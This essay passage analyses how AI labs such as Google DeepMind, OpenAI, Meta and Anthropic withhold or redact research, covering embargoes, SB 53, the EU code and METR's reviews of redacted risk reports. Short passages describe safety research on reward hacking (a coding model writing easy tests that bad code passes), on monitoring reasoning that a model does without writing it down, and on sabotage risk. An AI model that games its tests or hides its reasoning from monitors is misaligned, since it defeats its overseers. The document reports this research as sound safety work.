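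Requiring everyone to agree gives each member a veto. If each of six people on a project independently has a 90% chance of favouring publication, the chance that all six do is about 53%. The true figure would probably be higher, because colleagues influence each other and usually want credit for their work. But one determined objector could keep a paper private indefinitely, and the policy sets no date for revisiting the decision. Conjecture reviews the policy itself every quarter, but the project leaders' role in that review is to check who has access to each project.

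Conjecture also calculated the risk of internal leaks, much as Wasil and colleagues later did. If 30 people are each 95% likely to keep the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that they all will. This suggests that a large lab that wants to protect a result has to limit who can read it inside the company, as well as not publish it.

Conjecture fires any employee who deliberately leaks an infohazard, including senior managers. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached the decision. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in a published order of succession decides. Employees are not ordinarily fired for mistakes, because Conjecture wanted them to report mistakes quickly.

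Secrecy has drawbacks that a lab's outside critics may not notice. Conjecture expected that people who couldn't discuss their main project with friends at work would feel isolated, and that isolated people would be more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone some work that wasn't secret, or telling a trusted colleague the outline of a project so that its members had someone to talk to. It also thought almost all research ideas are useful mainly because they help other people think, so keeping them private loses most of their value.

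Conjecture's policy covers who may know something in much more detail than how dangerous it has to be before sharing is restricted. In one example, an employee believes an experiment has a very small but positive chance of improving capabilities. The employee may discuss it normally if the chance is low and the idea helps alignment, and should ask someone if in doubt. The policy doesn't define "low", so two employees could reach different decisions, as Anthropic's reviewers could, though Conjecture's employees would know whom to ask.

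The document is strong evidence of what Conjecture told its staff to do in 2022. It doesn't record how the rules worked in practice, and a company with a few dozen people and little to publish can follow rules that would be unworkable at a large lab. But it weakens the case for Anthropic's silence, because Conjecture named the person in charge, the steps and the penalties, and a lab trying to catch up could learn from its list of infohazards only that labs value faster training.

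### The rule under competitive pressure

Critics doubted from the start that Anthropic could resist commercial pressure. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the essay didn't discuss incentives. He argued that the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that any claim that Anthropic would hold back anyway needed much more justification. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to any safety research Anthropic published.

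If the other labs ignored the work, the safety benefit that Anthropic weighs case by case would shrink to whatever academics and independent researchers could do with it. The point about incentives is a weaker objection to the publication rule than to the rest of Anthropic's strategy, because a company that wants to beat its competitors has good reason to keep its best training methods private. Anthropic could follow the rule perfectly for commercial reasons alone, so its publishing little capabilities research is poor evidence that it cares about acceleration.

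Commercial pressure works against restraint in building and releasing models. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* was worried to see another major company aim for cutting-edge capabilities, expecting those capabilities to leak somehow and contribute to races. By July 2026, the web page with Anthropic's publication rule also linked to an announcement of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as a "step change improvement" for that line of models.

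Other critics say that Anthropic has gone back on explicit promises. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would need before training or releasing more capable models. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, a freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that it might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. In 2026, TIME reported, citing company officials, that Anthropic was dropping the policy's central pledge, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West described the original pledge as a promise to stop building if the tools outstripped the company's ability to control them.

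Anthropic disputed part of this. The journalist added a further response from the company to the 2025 article, and a clarification that Anthropic had discussed the changes in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website. The word "quietly" was therefore a little unfair, though readers had to open the marked-up copy to find the changes. Anthropic gave its broader answer in the 2023 essay, where it called the problem a balancing act. It argued that many safety methods work only on large models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

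That answer explains why Anthropic builds powerful models, but it doesn't require the company to publish how it builds them, so it is consistent with the publication rule. The critics' examples concern the training and release of models, not papers, but they do affect how much weight to give the word "generally" in the rule. The 2023 pledge was far more precise than the publication rule, and Anthropic still dropped it. Journalists could report the change because Anthropic had published both versions. If Anthropic relaxed the publication rule, outsiders would see more capabilities papers, but if it started to withhold safety research for commercial reasons, they couldn't tell the withheld papers from papers that nobody had written.

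## 2023–2026: papers held back for competition and reputation

At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told researchers that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. A few weeks later, Anthropic said it published little capabilities research because of the risk of accelerating AI progress.

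Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the *Washington Post*. The reporters interviewed 11 current and former employees about Google's wider push to launch products, but they cited only those two as sources for the new rule. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* excerpted the article in May 2023, and Fox Business relayed the same article.

### Google's papers wait for products

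Dean had run his department much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Google researchers had also introduced the transformer, the T in ChatGPT, in 2017. Dean was well placed to know how much rivals gained from this work, so his complaint is fairly good evidence that publishing helps rivals keep up. Reading Google's papers may explain how OpenAI kept up, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI released a popular chatbot before Google, which had the transformer first.

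Dean's rule resembles the "evented release" that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, except that the lab waits for its own product launch. For the data-ordering paper, Google would train its next model with the method, sell the model and then publish. But Google might also try the method and drop it, or a team might write a theoretical paper about why the order of training data matters. Neither would lead to a product, so the rule, taken literally, would keep both papers private permanently, even though Google would have little commercial reason to withhold them.

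Dean may have meant something looser, since two people's memories of a meeting are poor evidence of exact wording. It is also unclear who decided when research had become a product.

### Two reasons in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The report covers the model's test results and OpenAI's safety work, but leaves out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons. This is unusually good evidence of a commercial motive because the company stated it in its own report.

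OpenAI gave the two reasons together for the whole list of omissions, so readers can't tell which reason applies to which item. Misuse is a poor reason for hiding the hardware, since a fraudster gains nothing from knowing which chips OpenAI used. Acceleration is a better reason, because a lab trying to catch up could use the model's size and compute to plan its budget, and the training method to decide how to spend it. But a company that cared only about competition would leave out the same items.

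OpenAI also said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. This makes sense if the worry is safety, and it would do little commercial harm if the advisers kept the details secret. But OpenAI would choose the advisers and could ignore their advice.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google merged its Brain lab with DeepMind in April 2023. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that the combined lab, Google DeepMind, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

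DeepMind's best-known change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the delay lasted up to six months and, more importantly, that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. A researcher with a conference deadline four months away would miss it under a fixed six-month embargo, but might meet it if the delay could be shorter.

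Requiring several approvals makes refusal more likely even if every approver is fair. An approver may be blamed for letting through a paper that helps OpenAI, but one who blocks a harmless paper will probably hear complaints only from its authors. Conjecture's policy also required many people to agree, but some of them were members of the project, who presumably wanted credit for their work. A DeepMind colleague from another team has less reason to want the paper published.

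Three former scientists told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that could help competitors, or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, compared with models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The first group would include most capability-sensitive papers. The second group is more like the papers Google softened in 2020.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* gives two examples from the newspaper's report. DeepMind reportedly held back research that showed Google's own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second decision is surprising because the two companies compete. DeepMind may not have wanted to look hostile or invite similar papers about Gemini. It may also have wanted OpenAI to fix the weaknesses first, which would be a safety reason. Both companies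 sell access to their models, so outsiders could make similar comparisons, though without DeepMind's knowledge of how Gemini works internally.

A current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," as Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports. Not publishing the paper at all goes further than an embargo. A six-month embargo would have moved its release from June to December 2017, and OpenAI didn't release its first GPT model until June 2018. The delay might have slowed OpenAI by a few months, but the paper would still have been useful to it, so Google would have had to withhold the paper to keep the idea from OpenAI.

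According to the summary in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The reply doesn't dispute the embargo. The existence of stricter rules is well supported, with seven sources and no denial. The accounts of particular blocked papers are weaker because nobody outside DeepMind can read them. Later articles on the embargo add little, as nearly all of them summarise the *Financial Times*.

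The reports also leave the most important word, "strategic", undefined. The data-ordering paper would surely qualify, but a paper on making models admit uncertainty might help a product, a rival and a safety team equally. It is unclear from the reporting who classifies such a paper or whether its authors can dispute the label.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing work as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is not a close fit as an example, because it predicts the shapes of proteins and the reported embargo concerns generative AI, where Google competes with OpenAI. Her general worry that researchers in other industries will have less of DeepMind's work to use applies better to papers about language models.

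### Whether safety papers get through more easily

An embargo aimed at competitors could exempt safety research, because a company loses little by telling others how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety, discussed publishing in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The host, Wiblin, recorded it on 4 December 2025, eight months after the *Financial Times* report. Shah emphasized that he was speaking for himself, not Google.

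He didn't describe any exemption for safety papers. But he said DeepMind had published its methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and later its tests of whether models can act stealthily and recognise their own situation. He wanted to keep publishing such papers "where we can". His team was about to release a method for measuring how much reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down, which affects whether people can monitor it.

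Shah attributed delays in this area to the extra work that publication takes, not to competition. An evaluation may be good enough for an internal decision long before it is robust and well enough written up to publish. If he is right, some of the safety papers that DeepMind might appear to have withheld are just unfinished.

Wiblin also asked Shah about the safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Shah recalled that Mowshowitz's main objection concerned a cybersecurity test. The test was important to DeepMind's conclusion that the model hadn't reached a dangerous level of skill, but the report didn't give the test's scores. Shah replied that the test was still changing, and that publishing the details would mean explaining every change in the next report. Wiblin said a cynic would find it convenient for a test to be good enough to clear a model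 but not to describe. Shah's reason is plausible, but readers of the report can't check it.

A DeepMind paper on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating, is a better test of how the lab treats safety research that could also help competitors. A coding model might write tests that are too easy, then write bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the easy tests because they lead to a high score later. In DeepMind's method, called MONA, an overseer judges each step when the model takes it, including how useful it is likely to be. Later results don't affect the reward for that step, so the model no longer benefits from writing easy tests.

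In the interview, Shah guessed that at current capability levels MONA might also make models better at their tasks, because feedback on each step is more precise than one score at the end. He said the paper doesn't really examine the question. A method that might improve reinforcement learning is capability-sensitive, but DeepMind published the paper in January 2025. That was before the *Financial Times* report, so the paper may not have been reviewed under the same rules.

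DeepMind has continued to publish safety work since then. In April 2025 about 30 of its staff set out the lab's approach to AGI safety in a long paper, and the lab later published a plan for catching hostile behaviour by its AI agents. Reviewers may exempt safety papers, or they may not consider them strategic. The difference matters to authors because an exemption would protect a safety paper from being held back even if it contained a useful training trick.

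Shah mentioned acceleration when explaining why he distrusts fixed commitments to share information. He said he was fairly uncertain about it, but that one could think it a high priority for companies to keep their algorithmic progress from spreading. A company that thought so would have to weigh the value of telling outsiders more against the risk of a leak. Shah did not say that DeepMind's publication rules were based on this concern.

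### After the reorganisation of 2026

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind when it introduced the embargo, stepped down as chief executive and became the lab's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean, who had announced the 2023 rule, left Google on the same day to start a company.

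It isn't known whether the rules changed as a result. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". That autonomy could include deciding what to publish, or it could cover only the choice of projects. Neither this article nor Nolan's later one on DeepMind's staff reports that Google changed the embargo.

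The later article does suggest that the rules had a drawback, based on figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, and his researchers think those rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to work for.

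Publication rules were probably not the main reason people left DeepMind. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish capabilities research, and 14% went to OpenAI. Staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Publication rules could have mattered more to those who founded their own companies, or to academics who never applied.

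If the rules did drive researchers away, they partly defeated their purpose. Researchers who move to a rival can't legally take documents, but they remember which methods worked. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind. A six-month embargo does little to keep a paper's methods from these companies if one of its authors joins them after three months.

### Meta's extra review

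Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, known as FAIR, had a strong tradition of openness and developed PyTorch, free software that researchers around the world use to build neural networks. In autumn 2025, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that FAIR's research would need an additional review before publication.

Two people familiar with the matter described the new requirement to The Information, and six said that some members of FAIR saw it as a restriction on their freedom to share research. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* is less cautious, attributing the existence of the review to all six.

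Meta's aim was apparently commercial. It had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time on sharing research, which can help competitors. But reviewers would need a more specific criterion than this general direction to decide on a paper. The summaries by The Decoder and the German technology site heise also don't identify who could approve or stop a paper. This matters because a reviewer inside FAIR would judge papers differently from one on the team that builds Meta's commercial models.

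heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson's denial: "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." The denial and the staff's reported complaint can both be true, because the staff objected to the extra review step. A second review can take months or discourage researchers from submitting a paper, even if nobody refuses permission.

Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR and was its chief scientist, was so bothered by the changes that in September he told colleagues perhaps he should quit. In November he announced he was leaving to start a company. His departure is weak evidence of how strict the review was. The Decoder reports that he was also unhappy about the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs, and he had long rejected the large language models that Meta was spending most heavily on.

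### Complaints at OpenAI

Miles Brundage proposed pre-publication risk assessment in 2018 and signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. He left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because of its limits on publishing. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI attracted so much attention, and reviewed its publications from "so many different angles", that he struggled to publish on everything important to him. He said the constraints had "become too much".

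Brundage's account is better evidence than most accounts of publication review because he used his own name and described his own experience. He was also on good terms with the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on a draft of the post, and that OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

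Brundage worked on policy, so commercial secrets were probably not the main obstacle to publishing his papers. He cited OpenAI's high profile, which suggests that the obstacle was concern about reputation. Few people notice when a university researcher writes about the risks of AI, but a journalist may treat the same statement from OpenAI as a confession or a lobbying position. If reviewers from several departments each raise a reasonable objection, an author could be left with little to say. OpenAI didn't answer the complaint directly. Its spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage a chance to have a wider impact.

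An earlier dispute suggested that OpenAI's leaders cared about how research portrayed the company. In 2023 Altman, the chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner wasn't an employee and had already published the paper, so this wasn't prepublication review. But a reviewer who learned of the dispute would know how Altman might react to a similar paper.

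When Brundage left, OpenAI's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, took over the economists in Brundage's group. A member of that team, Tom Cunningham, quit in September 2025. *Wired* reported that he had concluded that publishing high-quality research had become difficult. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which excerpts the *Wired* article.

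Four unnamed people told *Wired* that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Cunningham declined to comment, so the account of his views comes from people who knew of his message. The accounts don't identify a particular study that OpenAI stopped. They could refer to outright refusals, long rounds of edits, or economists who stopped proposing certain studies, expecting them to be refused.

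Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that *Wired* obtained. He wrote that he wasn't against discussing hard subjects, but that OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. He reasoned that OpenAI both studies AI and puts it into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

Kwon's aim would cause trouble as a criterion for reviewing papers, though it is hard to object to as a general ambition. Suppose the team found that companies using AI were hiring fewer junior accountants. The finding could be accurate and useful to a government long before anyone at OpenAI had a solution, and a reviewer who waited for one could delay the paper indefinitely. A study that found AI saved accountants an hour a day wouldn't need a solution, so the criterion would delay papers with bad news more than those with good news. Kwon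 may not have meant it as a rule for individual papers.

OpenAI also said it had only expanded the economics team's scope. In a statement reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, it called the team's analysis rigorous and said it helps the public understand where benefits are emerging and where disruption may follow. Publishing a paper on disruption would be better evidence of this than the statement. Gizmodo mentions one recent finding by the team, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

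It is unclear who at OpenAI has the final say on an economics paper. Chatterji runs the team and, according to *Wired*, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. Cunningham's worry is easier to understand given that the people who defend the company in public also manage those who study its effects, though this doesn't prove that Lehane ever read a draft.

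### What counting papers would reveal

Companies and reporters have given publication figures that differ too much to show whether these rules have led the labs to publish less. The *Washington Post*'s figure of nearly 500 studies since 2019 averages a little over 100 a year. But Dean claimed in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI alone in a single year, so the two figures must come from different lists. According to *Shifting Tides*, on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded to the *Financial Times* in 2025 by saying that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

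Even a reliable count of published papers could miss an embargo. A lab that finishes ten strategic papers a month and introduces a six-month embargo in January would publish none of them until July, and only 60 that year instead of 120. The next year it would publish 120 again, all six months old, so comparing that year with the year before the embargo would show no change. If the lab instead permanently withheld a quarter of its papers, it would publish 90 every year. A fall that lasts one year could therefore come from an embargo, while a lasting fall suggests that the lab is withholding papers.

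Staff growth also complicates the comparison. Zeki estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. At that rate, headcount doubles in three years, so a lab that kept publishing the same number of papers a year would halve its output per person. That wouldn't prove that reviewers had become stricter, since many of the new staff may have joined to build products rather than write papers.

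The subjects of the papers would be more informative than the total number. If DeepMind published hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and safety but almost nothing on how it trains Gemini, both its reply to the *Financial Times* and its researchers' complaint would be accurate. Someone could test this by sorting several years of papers by subject and checking whether the number on language model training fell while the others held steady. The share of finished papers that reviewers stopped would be an even better measure, but only the labs have that figure.

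### Whether commercial secrecy slows AI development

One could welcome commercial secrecy because it reduces acceleration risk. A competitor who can't read the data-ordering paper is delayed just as long whether the reviewer withheld it for safety or for profit. The commercial motive may even be more dependable, since competition gives a company more reason to guard its methods while pressuring it to abandon burdensome safety promises.

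A reviewer who protects the company also blocks papers that would not help a competitor catch up. The table compares five kinds of paper, based on the cases above and the hypothetical data-ordering example.

| Kind of paper | Would withholding it slow followers? | What would outsiders lose? |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Yes, until they find it themselves | A chance to check the claimed saving |
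| A comparison in which the lab's model does worse than a rival's | Hardly at all | Evidence for customers and regulators |
| A study of flaws in a rival's model | Hardly at all | A warning to the model's users |
| A safety method that may also improve performance | Perhaps | A way to make other labs' models safer |
| A study of jobs that AI may replace | No | Evidence for governments |

Only the first row is a clear gain for someone worried about acceleration. The fourth is a dilemma, and the other three are losses. Whether commercial secrecy is good on balance therefore depends on the mix of papers a lab holds back, and the reporting suggests that DeepMind held back both useful methods and embarrassing comparisons.

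A lab can become more secretive and develop models faster at the same time. Meta wanted FAIR to spend less time sharing research and more time helping its products. Some DeepMind staff told Nolan that their lab had become more focused on improving and selling Gemini. A scientist who no longer spends two months writing and defending a paper may spend them making the next model more capable, while the labs trying to catch up learn less.

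Wasil and colleagues argued against open publication partly because a bigger lead gives the leading lab time to be careful. That argument applies only if the lab withholding papers is in the lead. In August 2026, more than a year after the embargo became public, Micah Hill-Smith of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and several others. Google might have been further behind if it had published everything, but withholding papers didn't give it a lead that it could have used to take more time on safety.

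Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny, which weakens the case for publishing. Shah said he had asked policy specialists how they used DeepMind's safety reports. Some told him they valued the details about evaluations, but when he asked whether they had read the paper that gave more of those details, most had never heard of it. People who build evaluations did find the papers useful, so scrutiny through publication may depend on a fairly small group of technical readers.

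Shah would rather have outside auditors spend a long time inside a company and then publish a report, probably with some redactions. Auditors could examine an unfinished test or an unflattering comparison without revealing training methods to competitors, which would avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. But the company would still have an interest in what the auditors published, and auditors who needed its consent to publish an embarrassing result would be in much the same position as its own researchers. In October 2026, Reuters described disputes over this kind of arrangement, in which labs had control over outside evaluators' reports.

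## 2025–2026: redactions that outsiders can check

Outsiders usually can't tell that a lab is holding back a research paper, because they don't know the paper exists. But Google had promised to publish a document, so outsiders knew in spring 2025 that it was late.

In 2023, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations and the safety tests they had run. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without one. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the report once the model was generally available. About three weeks after the launch, it published a short model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a similar international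 pledge.

Critics could measure the model card's delay from the launch date, without help from Google's staff. DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers became public only because scientists described it to a newspaper. However, the length of the delay doesn't show why the model card was late. Google also had some control over the deadline, because it decided when to stop calling the model experimental.

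### What California requires

California's SB 53 law, in force since January 2026, makes this kind of promise a legal duty. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the framework describes how a developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Every developer the law covers must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, lists the report's basic contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic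 risk assessments, give the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part.

A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of any redactions in the published version, as far as the reasons for them allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

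Suppose a lab trains a model with the invented data-ordering method, and its risk assessment explains that the model improved faster than expected because of it. The lab could replace the explanation with "details of a training method, removed as a trade secret". Readers would know roughly what was missing. A follower would learn that some training method had made a difference, but not which one.

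Embarrassment isn't a permitted ground for redaction, which is an improvement on Google's 2020 reviews. But a lab could use the label "trade secret" just as easily for commercial reasons as out of worry about speeding up AI development.

A lab can also avoid the duty by leaving the explanation out of the document. *SB 53* requires large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments, and a summary can omit a sentence without redacting it. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an omission that changed the meaning of the whole report could still violate it.

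No outsider routinely compares the redacted version with the original. The retained original matters mainly if the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, starts an investigation. Like the time-stamped repositories proposed in 2023, the original lets someone check later what the lab knew when it made the decision.

The law also sets no date for lifting a redaction. Under the simple model used earlier for embargoes, a follower that needs a year on average to find a method has less than a 1% chance of still lacking it after five years. For a follower that needs two years on average, the chance is about 8%. Most training secrets will probably have lost their commercial value by the time developers may delete the originals, so a rule requiring developers to publish them then would do little commercial harm. Some details redacted for public safety, such as those about a pathogen, would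 need to stay redacted.

### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

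Unlike California's law, the code does not require labs to describe and justify each redaction in the published version, so the public gets a poorer description of what was removed. Its main advantage is that the EU's AI Office receives the model report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and can therefore read what a lab removed from the published version. Signatories must also keep detailed documentation for at least ten years.

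### Anthropic's rules for its risk reports

Anthropic goes further than either set of rules in some respects. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic explains what dangers its models pose and why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report.

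Anthropic says it will try to minimise redactions and gives a non-exhaustive list of grounds for them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

Redaction labels can be general enough to hide the subject of the removed text. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted", between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. The next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell how long the redacted one was either.

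More people inside the company can check the redactions. At least 200 employees receive the full report, all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. An employee who thinks a redaction hides something embarrassing can therefore read the text and complain. The Anthropic employee who described the company's infohazard review of research papers in 2023 did not mention staff access to withheld text or a way to complain.

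Anthropic also had one of its Claude models check a draft section of its August 2026 report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The 24-minute review described the section as candid but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the model rated among the most informative. Anthropic published this criticism, which helps readers more than a general assurance would. But the company had trained the reviewer, and it still kept the incident out of the report.

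Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report meets two conditions. First, it covers either a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or a dramatic speed-up in progress that probably comes from automated research. Second, it is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

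Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of Anthropic's board, has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

When such a review takes place, the reviewer gets the full report apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer then comments publicly on what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are right, whether the redactions strike a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affect any disagreement with the report's claims. The last question is especially useful because the length of a redaction doesn't show how much it matters, and even a short one may remove the number on which the whole argument depends.

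As with the outside reviewers that Wasil and colleagues considered, a few careful outside readers add little to the risk of a leak when at least 200 employees already have the full report.

### What METR found behind the redactions

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried this kind of review before the current policy existed. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full and public versions of a report on whether Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had removed technical details from the public version about how it filtered training data and trained models, how its models differed, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that these details could plausibly help competitors and thought the redactions were reasonable.

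METR still asked for one change. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR's conclusion relied on that evidence. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It didn't publish the estimate, so readers could learn what kind of evidence METR had seen without competitors learning how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving.

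A second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages, each with a footnote. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have given "public safety and operational security" as the reason for the fifth.

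METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

This is good evidence that the five redactions were reasonable, because METR had read the passages and was willing to criticise other parts of the report. The labels were less reliable. METR wanted to correct two of the five, even though Anthropic knew that someone would check them. Anthropic had also shared other information only in private correspondence, and METR didn't review whether it was right to leave that information out of the report. Omissions like these are much harder for an outside reader to judge than redactions.

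### When acceleration was the stated reason

The redactions in November 2026 were much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

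Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders almost never see a lab state in writing that it removed particular material from a research paper for this reason.

Anthropic had mixed motives even for these redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In it, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

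METR was able to publish its main conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. The redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, so competitors didn't learn what was causing the speed-up.

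METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. California's law makes an exception for this problem by requiring a developer to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. This is sensible, but it means readers get the vaguest descriptions of the most sensitive material.

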